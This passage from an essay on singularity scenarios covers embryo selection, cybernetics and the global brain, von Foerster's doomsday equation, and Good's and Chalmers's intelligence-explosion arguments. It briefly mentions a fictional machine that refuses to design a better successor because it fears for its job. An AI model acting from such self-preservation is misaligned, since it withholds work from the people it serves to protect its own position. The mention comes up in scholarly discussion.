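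In September 2026 a rival company, Nucleus Genomics, advertised 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who did not screen would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is about 7 points, or 5 with five embryos. The company says its score explains 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. With r² = 0.19 the formula above gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is correct. The 19 per cent is less certain, because it comes from a single verbal and numerical reasoning test taken by siblings of European ancestry in a British database, after an adjustment for the test's unreliability.

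A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. Selecting embryos by score can raise average intelligence across thousands of families and still result in the wrong choice for many of them, so the watchdog's finding is compatible with the 7 points.

Another reason for caution, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, is that some of the supposedly genetic effects in these scores are really social, because people who are genetically alike often live in the same places and in similar circumstances. Comparing siblings removes much of that error, since they usually grow up in the same home, but it doesn't fix the scores' poor performance for families of non-European ancestry.

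### Several generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought selection could achieve much more if embryos did not have to grow up before producing the next generation. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory picks the best embryos, takes stem cells from them, turns the cells into sperm and eggs, crosses these to make new embryos, and then selects again. Each round would take perhaps six months, compared with 20 to 30 years for a human generation.

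Picking the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds would add about 58 points (5 × 11.5) in two and a half years, if the predictor were perfect and the spread among embryos stayed the same. With the 2019 score, the total would be 17. Both figures are too high, because selection gradually reduces the genetic variation among the embryos, and a score based on living people may fail for combinations of genes that no living person has.

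According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. Nobody knows whether damage would accumulate over repeated rounds in a dish. The method would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which could deter many people.

Even if iterated embryo selection worked, it would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because the scientists running it would be no more intelligent in the fifth round than in the first. Feedback would begin only when the resulting children grew up and became geneticists. Adding 58 points to an average IQ of 100 would also give 158, which is about the level of the most intelligent people already alive and well short of superintelligence.

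### What clinics and the law allow

Parents in the United States can already pay to have embryos scored for intelligence. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks. The 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the evidence for such screening comes from modelling rather than from children.

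The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, even for disease. It ruled out selection for nonmedical traits altogether, but its advice is not legally binding. The UK, Germany and France have banned polygenic embryo selection, though Live Science notes that loopholes remain. Parents can easily get around limits on what a clinic tests for if they can obtain the raw data. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how couples in the American market could have one company test their embryos for disease, then forward the files to Nucleus for an IQ prediction.

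Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. British law forbids clinics from implanting embryos with edited nuclear DNA, and since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of germline editing. No child is known to have been edited for intelligence.

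Enthusiasts still see editing as the way past the limits of selection. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), a roadmap by supporters, starts with screening, which it says makes only "(slightly)" super babies, and then turns to editing. Gwern argues in *Embryo Editing* that failed implantations matter less with editing, because every edited embryo carries much the same gain, while a couple relying on selection must settle for a lower-scoring embryo if they lose their best one.

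Gene editing requires more precise genetic knowledge than embryo selection does. The variants in a polygenic score are often only located near the ones that affect the brain. These nearby variants are still useful for ranking embryos, because the two are usually inherited together, but editing them would do nothing. Each variant's effect is also tiny. If a typical variant added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 correct edits, each of which could affect other traits. According to an AFHU press release on the 2019 study, the genes associated with high IQ are also somewhat associated with anorexia.

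### A loop that takes decades

A person born from an embryo selected in 2026 will not finish a doctorate before about 2050. If each generation took 25 years and gained 7 IQ points, a century of selection would add 28 points, but only in families that used it in every generation.

Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to the reading-group notes *SRG 4*. That is 7.5 points in 25 years, slightly more than Nucleus promises from ten embryos. The rise reached whole populations, and no intelligence explosion followed. Researchers disagree about how much of it was a real gain in intelligence, so this rough comparison isn't conclusive.

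Brains also have physical limits. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, and Chaisson suggested that the brain's demand for energy may also cap its size. Pearce would get round the first limit by reshaping the skull later in life. Energy may be less of a problem than it was for our ancestors, since most people in rich countries could easily eat more. Signal speed is harder to change. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while signals in electronic circuits travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Enlarging a brain lengthens the delay. A brain with eight times the volume would be twice as wide, so a signal would take twice as long to cross it.

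Modest gains can still matter. Shulman and Bostrom call human ability a major input to science, and a small shift in an average has a large effect at the extremes. If a whole population gained 7.5 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would more than quadruple, from 0.13 per cent to 0.62 per cent. But few people would take part, and if only 2 per cent of births involved selection, the number above 145 would rise by about 7 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years from embryo selection alone.

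Those extra scientists might also work on fields other than genetics, including AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post from the institute that published Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools, leaves open whether iterated selection would make AI safer. Smarter people might be wiser about building AI, or they might just build it sooner. In the second case, biology would contribute to a singularity that happened in machines.

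By 2010, Vinge had little faith in the biological route. He told an AI conference that biological life has its virtues but in this context "doesn't have legs". He was talking about coupling people with computers, so the remark applies even more strongly to biology alone. He did not argue the point at length, but he noted that the human side of any network stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow. He still thought that slightly enhanced people could keep up with the early stages and perhaps influence them.

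## The cybernetic framing: feedback, control and the global brain

In the cybernetic framing, the connections between people and machines change, so individual brains could stay as they are. Embryo selection and gene editing would instead change people one brain at a time.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948), after the Greek word for a steersman, and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A steersman compares the boat's heading with the one he wants and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction opposes the error. A thermostat works the same way. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

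In this framing, a system is intelligent to the extent that it keeps the conditions it needs within bounds despite outside disturbances. Firms and whole societies can do this, as people can. The singularity could therefore be a change in how such a system is organised and need not involve any single superhuman machine.

### Ashby on regulation and selection

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the field's main theorists, worked out a limit on how well a regulator can perform. He presented this limit, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where "variety" means the number of different states a thing can be in.

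Suppose that currents push a boat off course by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 8, which makes nine possible disturbances. The rudder has three settings, which correct by 0, 3 or 6 degrees. A steersman who always picks the best one still ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees off. No amount of skill with those three settings will reduce the three outcomes to two. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses,

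provided that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. To hold the course exactly, the steersman needs nine settings.

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits any single controller, however clever. It also gives some support to people who expect superintelligence to take the form of a network, since eight billion people with their machines have far more possible responses than one mind. But the same people cause many of the disturbances (wars, frauds, bank runs), so connecting them increases the variety of disturbances as well as responses.

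Ashby also proposed a way to amplify intelligence. He argued that solving a problem means selecting the right item from many, as people do in an IQ test. Engineers had already amplified muscle power without strengthening anyone's muscles, and he thought they could amplify selection too. A person would state the criteria for success, and a machine would produce candidates until one met them.

Suppose a box has twenty switches, with 1,048,576 possible settings, and a lamp that lights only when all twenty switches are right. A person who tries one setting a second, working nonstop, will need about six days on average to light the lamp. A machine that tries a thousand a second will need about nine minutes, and the person only has to tell it to stop when the lamp lights. If each switch has its own lamp, the person or the machine needs at most twenty flips. This gain comes entirely from better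 feedback, not from greater speed or intelligence.

Ashby's amplifier shows that a machine can select better than its designer. The amplifier does not improve itself; Good added that step nine years later. It also needs a signal that shows when a candidate solution works. Testing a new drug takes years, and testing a new constitution may take generations, so a machine that proposes candidates faster may only increase the number waiting to be tested.

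### Turchin's metasystem transition

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who emigrated to the United States, described how new levels of control arise through metasystem transitions. A transition begins with a system that already does something useful, such as a cell that responds to light. The system multiplies, and the copies, which differ a little, become linked. Then a new mechanism appears that controls which copies act and when. The result is a metasystem, which can go through the same steps.

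Turchin read the history of animals and humans as a series of these transitions:

- control of position is movement;
- control of movement is irritability, the capacity to move in response to a stimulus;
- control of irritability is the complex reflex;
- control of reflexes is association, or learning;
- control of association is human thinking;
- control of human thinking is culture.

Turchin added that the level just below a new controller tends to expand. Once an animal can coordinate nerve cells, for example, more nerve cells become worth having. This positive feedback explains why a transition might cause a burst of growth. He expected the next transition to integrate individual humans, possibly by linking their nervous systems directly.

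Turchin's metasystem transition resembles the major transitions of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, but the criteria differ. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry look at whether the parts have merged and come to depend on the whole, while Turchin looks at whether something new controls the parts. An army might meet Turchin's criterion but not theirs, because its soldiers can go home and raise families without it.

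### Heylighen's global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who worked with Turchin, applied this scheme to the Internet. He defines the global brain as the intelligence that emerges from all people and technological agents interacting online, and describes it as a nervous system for society. The idea predates the Internet, and his paper *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces it through authors such as Herbert Spencer, who saw society as an organism, and H. G. Wells, who wanted a universal store of knowledge.

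His mechanism starts with easier coordination. When sending a message takes almost no money or effort, people who would gain from working together can find one another, which was previously too expensive or difficult.

Individuals can coordinate without exchanging messages. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, other ants follow it and strengthen it, and the colony settles on a good route that no ant planned. Biologists call this process, in which a trace left in a shared medium prompts another individual's next action, stigmergy. Wikipedia works in much the same way. One editor leaves an article half-finished, and a stranger sees the gap and fills it.

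Innovation then speeds up, because each new idea reaches more people who might improve it. Some of the new ideas are better ways to communicate, which make coordination easier again and complete the feedback loop.

Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden*, accepts that technology will bring an explosion in intelligence, but argues that this intelligence will be spread across people and artefacts rather than concentrated in one AI system. Two of Vinge's scenarios also fit the cybernetic framing. His Internet scenario is close to the global brain, and in Digital Gaia the system could end up regulating people too.

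Heylighen expects that within a few decades the global brain could have practical versions of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence. Search engines and sensors make the first two at least imaginable. But easier coordination doesn't imply benevolence, since it helps a lynch mob as readily as a relief effort.

### An equation that reached infinity in 2026

The cybernetic framing also produced the most precisely dated singularity in the literature. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and leading cyberneticist, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*.

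They started from the standard view that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so the population levels off along a logistic curve. Creatures that can communicate, they argued, can form coalitions, until the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better technology, lower mortality and faster growth. They let the growth rate rise with population N:

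N′/N = a₀N^(1/k)

When they fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, k came out at 0.99. The growth rate was thus almost exactly proportional to the number of people, and the growth was hyperbolic, with φ ≈ 2 in the notation of Sandberg's equation. The fitted curve is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. It missed the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. The formula becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, and each doubling takes about half of the time left until then.

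The exact day was partly a joke. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) notes. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time that he did not believe the population would become infinite. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would hold births level with deaths. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, calls the paper a model of cybernetic thinking because people had organised themselves out of the famines that Malthus expected to limit their numbers, and so would have to regulate those numbers on purpose.

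The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth in the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% | 0.9% |

Some writers date the failure to about 1970 and others to the 1990s, and the table shows why. The growth rate, the theory's subject, peaked in the 1960s and then fell, although the theory predicted it would keep rising. The population stayed above the formula's figures for another two decades because it had started above them. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), that the forecast would set a record "for the short length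 of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But it was more accurate than the professional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were too low.

That success was partly luck. Vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation were cutting death rates quickly while parents kept having large families, so growth was unusually fast for a few decades. Then birth rates fell too. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations, which do not include hunger or lack of space: family planning, education for women, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and the survival of more children, which meant parents needed fewer births.

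The formula would have failed in any case, because it eventually implied faster growth than human reproduction allows. It implied natural growth of about 4 per cent a year for the whole world by 2002, a rate few countries have ever much exceeded. By mid-2025, it implied that the population would double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his students assumed that growth rises with numbers and said little about how. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. Land is fixed, so for a given technology A there is a number of people it can feed, and before modern times population rose to about that number. In the simplest case N is proportional to A. Kremer then assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use the invention. Technology therefore grows at a rate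 proportional to the number of people:

A′/A = gN

Since N keeps pace with A, it follows that N′/N = gN, or N′ = gN². This is the φ = 2 curve again, now explained by the link between N and A.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further before Europeans reconnected them. The Old World had advanced furthest, followed by the others in the order listed, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But these are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in domesticable plants and animals.

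Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina (2006) extended the model to cover the slowdown. In their equations S is the surplus that each person produces above subsistence, and L is the share of people who can read:

N′ = aSN(1 − L)
S′ = bSN
L′ = cSL(1 − L)

When almost nobody can read, L is near zero, and population and surplus rise together hyperbolically. The surplus that speeds up this growth also pays for schools, which raise L. As L approaches 1, the factor (1 − L) shrinks towards zero and population growth stops. The surplus keeps growing, but only exponentially, because N is constant. Literacy stands in for everything that lowers birth rates, so the model's good fit to history does not show that reading is the cause.

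In both models, the loop breaks at the link between wealth and population. People still produced ideas after 1970, probably more than before, but the resulting wealth no longer led to more people. If machines could do the inventing, a rich society could build more inventors, and the loop might close again. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), which its author labels "very speculative", connects von Foerster's equation with the singularity.

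### After doomsday

Von Foerster's predicted date passed without incident. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), which follows a report in Ars Technica, describes his model as exponential. This common mistake obscures the point of von Foerster's paper, because exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

The fullest reassessment came a month earlier, in an essay for *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Nautilus, he found the mathematics sound but thought von Foerster had mistaken the demography of his own time for a permanent feature of the world. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. This counts against Kremer as well as von Foerster, because if a single law governed all of history, growth should not have stalled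 for so long. Birchenall would apply the same caution to forecasts of ever faster AI progress, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El fin del mundo del 13 de noviembre de 2026* (2026).

In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The date was never very firm either, since the interactive model in rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026* still gives a reasonable fit with doomsday moved to about 2100 and k raised to 1.17.

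The 1960 paper's birth-rate calculation has held up better than its title. Von Foerster and his students calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's rate at slightly less than half of the 1960 level. Population is still rising, mainly because people live longer and many are of childbearing age. Some governments pushed for lower birth rates, China's most of all, but nobody built a peoplo-stat for the world, and most of the correction came from couples deciding how many children they wanted. This result is encouraging for a cybernetician, since a very large system regulated itself without a central controller, but less so for anyone who expects the positive feedback to continue until it transforms the world.

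### Objections, and what Heylighen can answer

Turchin's theory has no measurable criterion for a metasystem transition, because he does not specify how much control a new level must have, or over how many of the parts. The printing press, the telegraph and the Web all tightened the links between people, and a reader could classify any or none of them as metasystem transitions. In a 1995 paper, Heylighen tried to sharpen the definition by proposing that a transition imposes a new constraint on how the parts vary, and that the whole gains variety as a result. This is an improvement, but there is no agreed way to count variety in a society, as there is in a simple system such as a boat with three rudder settings. We therefore cannot yet say whether the transition to a global brain is complete, under way or not yet begun, which makes the forecast very hard to falsify.

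The Internet also shows no sign of unified goals. Its users sell things, quarrel and spy on one another, and several governments have walled off their part of it. Heylighen answers that regulation does not need a commander. No single neuron commands the brain, and *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) treats the market as a distributed control system. If wheat runs short, its price rises, farmers plant more, and the shortage shrinks, although no one has set a target for the world's wheat.

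This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a central will, but it works less well against the worry about conflict. A market corrects only the shortages that somebody will pay to correct, and it did not correct the build-up of carbon dioxide. The neurons in a brain carry nearly the same genes and die together, so they have little to gain by competing, whereas people and states can prosper at one another's expense. *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021) discusses a transition in which people become something like neurons in a planetary brain. The comparison will hold only if something first makes cooperation more rewarding than cheating.

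Faster links can also make a system less stable. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent, though prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The programs reacted to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further. Regulators responded with a form of negative feedback, rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The global brain would need many such controls, each of which would slow it down.

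Energy also limits growth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as humanity now uses, which leaves room for energy use to double about thirteen times. If the first doubling took thirty years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all thirteen would be over within sixty years. Heylighen could reply that progress consists largely in doing more with less, so a society can become much more capable without using more energy. Computing partly supports this argument, since the energy needed for one calculation has fallen enormously. But total consumption has still risen, because people have responded by doing far more calculations. Human attention is even scarcer, since a person with a thousand times more to read has no more hours to read it.

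Heylighen's forecast does not require unlimited growth, however. In a phase transition, such as water freezing, the change is rapid and then stops, leaving the same material in a different arrangement. A global brain could form in this way and then level off. He complains that predictions of doom, including those about runaway robots, neglect "both the promises and limitations of self-organization". These limitations also apply to his own forecast, and their best-documented example is the history of world population.

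## The informatic framing: intelligence as computation

In the informatic framing, intelligence is information processing. A chess program takes in a position, works through possible replies and outputs a move. On this view, a person choosing a career does the same kind of thing, though the process is far more complicated. If so, people can copy intelligence exactly, run it on faster hardware and rewrite it, as they can with software. It can also improve at the pace of computers, without waiting for births, schooling or social reform.

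Cyberneticians also study information, but they look at whole systems that regulate themselves, such as a market or Heylighen's global brain. In the informatic framing, the unit is a program. Copying a program takes minutes, and the copy contains everything the original has learned. Nobody could duplicate the world wheat market that quickly, with all its farmers and traders.

### Lanier and "cybernetic totalism"

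The computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked this outlook in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), calling it "cybernetic totalism". The name is confusing because he did not mean cybernetics itself. He admired Wiener's comparison between steering a boat and regulating a machine, and objected only to people who treat it as the one way to understand everything. The American Prospect took "cybernetic" to mean that the computer is at the core of the theory.

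Three of the six beliefs Lanier lists clearly belong to the informatic framing: that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) will improve both the quality and quantity of information systems. A fourth extends Darwin's theory to all creativity and culture, which is closer to Kurzweil's evolutionary argument. The other two are that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that biology and physics will soon merge with computer science and transform human life, perhaps around 2020.

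People can hold some of these beliefs without the rest, so an objection to all of them together may not apply to someone who accepts only some. Kurzweil, for example, replying in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, agreed with Lanier about subjective experience. Lanier's point about Moore's law is harder to avoid. *Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”* (Lanier, 2001) contrasts the rapid improvement of hardware with a lack of qualitative improvement in software. Software has improved a lot since then, but the contrast is still a fair objection to forecasts based on the price of chips.

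### Good's intelligence explosion

The framing's central argument is older than Moore's law. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later authors often omit when they quote him.

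Good was arguing partly against B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He suggested that this machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he added that the value might be negative.

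Good's machine would be a large artificial neural network. It would learn from reward and punishment, and people would teach it in ordinary language, much as they teach a child. He expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than those in the brain. But the cerebral cortex has billions of neurons working at once, so he thought the machine would probably need a great many parts working in parallel too.

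Good's argument has a gap because it compares his machine with "any man". A large computer is the work of thousands of people, using tools and discoveries from thousands more. A machine could easily outdo each of them at design and still be less capable than all of them together. Running thousands of copies of the machine would help, but the explosion would then depend on how much hardware its owners could afford.

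### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
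2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++ unless something keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He calls anything that does this a defeater, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough, and that the result will count as AI. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that, in that case, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes.

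This reply saves the premise but gives up part of the informatic framing, because nobody could copy or speed up such a machine as they would a program. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers pointed out that his argument never equates intelligence with information processing. He says it works equally well for people who equate intelligence with understanding. The framing matters mainly for the timetable, since Chalmers expects hardware much faster than the brain to make the later steps quick.

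Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it sooner. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet. Our existence therefore tells us little about how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers was inclined to think it is not so hard, but he moved the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

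The second premise requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Emulation does not, because beyond a certain point, making a model of a brain more faithful does not make it more intelligent. So emulation, his best argument for the first premise, does not directly support the second. Chalmers expects emulation to speed up the search for a better method, which is plausible, but such a search is less certain to succeed than a routine upgrade.

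### One quantity or many

All three premises assume that people and machines can be compared on a single scale of intelligence, but many researchers doubt that such a scale exists. A program may calculate far better than any human but judge character far worse. Even if people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, the same may not be true of machines.

Chalmers can do without a single scale. Let G be one specific ability, say programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. Suppose that people can build a program with δ times their own level of G, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that a system with more G than another has at least proportionately more G′. Then, if G₀ is the human level,

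- the first program has δG₀,
- it can build a second with at least δ²G₀,
- and the nth program can have at least δⁿG₀.

Programming ability then explodes, whatever intelligence is. But for the explosion to matter, something else people care about, such as the ability to do science, must rise with it. Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in programming ability always bring some increase in the other ability. He adds that a brilliant programmer without much scientific talent might still build a machine that has it. The mathematics cannot determine how many abilities would rise together, so his reformulated argument is consistent with a world where machines program at a superhuman level but are no better than people at diplomacy.

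Whether machine intelligence appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, the gains grow each time, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. It would be safer to measure something with natural units, such as the time a system takes to solve a given problem.

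### Does more ability mean better design?

Chalmers regards the argument's most important assumption as the claim that G′ rises at least in proportion to G, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The table sets human ability at 1 and shows what happens if the first generation gains 10 per cent and later gains follow different patterns.

| Gain in each generation | Ability after 10 generations | Ability after 49 generations |
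|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 107 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, but only constant gains produce anything like an explosion. In the middle row, ability has no ceiling but grows so slowly that the lack of a ceiling hardly matters. In the last row, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

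The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains like those in the last row approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. McDermott's example doesn't fit that definition, but nobody knows whether real machines would either. As evidence for his argument, Chalmers says that small differences in human design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example shows that talent matters a great deal when a particular set of discoveries is within reach, but it gives no reason to think that the next equal increase in talent would achieve as much.

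A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of the intelligence explosion argument, in which a "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching, including the teaching of teachers, and so sets off a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because brains can learn only so much. Programmers don't face the second limit, since they can change the system that learns. Whether they face the first is an empirical question that measurements of AI systems doing AI research can help to answer.

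### Speed and other obstacles

Greater speed could make up for small gains in intelligence. Chalmers imagines machines that each need two years of their own time to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first successor takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so any number of generations would take less than four years in total. At constant speed, 49 generations would take 98 years.

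Speed could not double 49 times, because the last machine would have to be about 560 trillion times as fast as the first. But if speed doubles ten times and then stays constant, all 49 generations still take only about four years and one month. The calculation assumes that designing a machine requires only thinking. If each generation also needs six months in a chip factory, the factory work alone takes more than 24 years.

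Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of resources, such as energy, but he thinks there are enough for many generations of AI+. He considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. People might decide against building such machines, or the machines might not want successors. Good had mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears for its job, and had replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. Chalmers discussed a government ban on such machines with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that the United States would not impose one because another country might then build them first.

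### A brain at a thousand times human speed

Emulation rests on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the pattern of its processing and not on the material that carries it. Many things do depend on their material, so a simulated rainstorm, as Chalmers notes, is not wet. A simulated computer is still a computer, though, and people who accept substrate independence think minds are like computers in this respect.

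One proposed way to emulate a brain is to freeze it, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model of how neurons behave. Some people hope to outlive their bodies this way, but emulation matters to the singularity because of what an emulated person could do.

Suppose engineers emulate a physicist and run the emulation at 1,000 times human speed. She could solve a problem that would have taken her ten years of pure thought in less than four days. But waiting one minute for a human colleague to answer a question would feel to her like nearly 17 hours, and a week-long experiment would feel like 19 years.

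A sped-up copy of a physicist would achieve what the original could have achieved with far more time, which might be a great deal, but she would not have any ideas that the original could never have reached. Vinge made a similar point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence, but he thinks that enough speed would be nearly equivalent to greater intelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Most of that project's workers, however, were building and running factories to produce uranium and plutonium for the first atomic bombs, and faster thinking would not have made the factories run much faster.

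Substrate independence doesn't guarantee the thousandfold speed either. It implies only that the pattern could run on another material, not that anyone can record the pattern in enough detail or afford hardware that runs it so fast. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom thought that a sufficiently detailed emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was more cautious, guessing that simulating individual cells and their connections would take until the end of this century, the remaining structure of the brain another century, and the body and its surroundings a century after that.

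### Would she be conscious?

An emulation that behaves like the physicist has her abilities, but it might have no experiences. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he produces answers that look like a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of it, and a computer running the same program does nothing more than he does. Chalmers reports that Searle believes even a successful emulation of a brain need not have a mind.

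Functionalists believe that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and what each of them does, so the right organisation would produce a mind in silicon as well as in neurons. They often reply to Searle that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese although he does not. Chalmers offers a different argument. Suppose surgeons replace the physicist's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so that her behaviour never changes. If the final, all-silicon brain is not conscious, her consciousness either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded little by little. In the first case, a single neuron made all the difference. In the second, there was a time when she saw the world in washed-out colours but sincerely insisted that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers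 finds both possibilities so implausible that he concludes she would stay conscious throughout.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that silicon obviously cannot support a mind, but it isn't a proof. Chalmers concedes that fading consciousness, though strange, is logically possible. With the chips in place, she would say the same things whether or not she still felt anything, so asking her would not settle the matter. Chalmers also holds that a complete physical description of a brain would still leave open what its experiences are like. He can therefore accept that an emulation would be conscious without accepting Lanier's third belief, that subjective experience doesn't matter.

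An intelligence explosion does not depend on whether Searle is right, or on Pearce's doubts about digital consciousness, because Chalmers's main argument defines intelligence by what a system does. But if Searle is right, choosing to become an emulation would be a terrible mistake.

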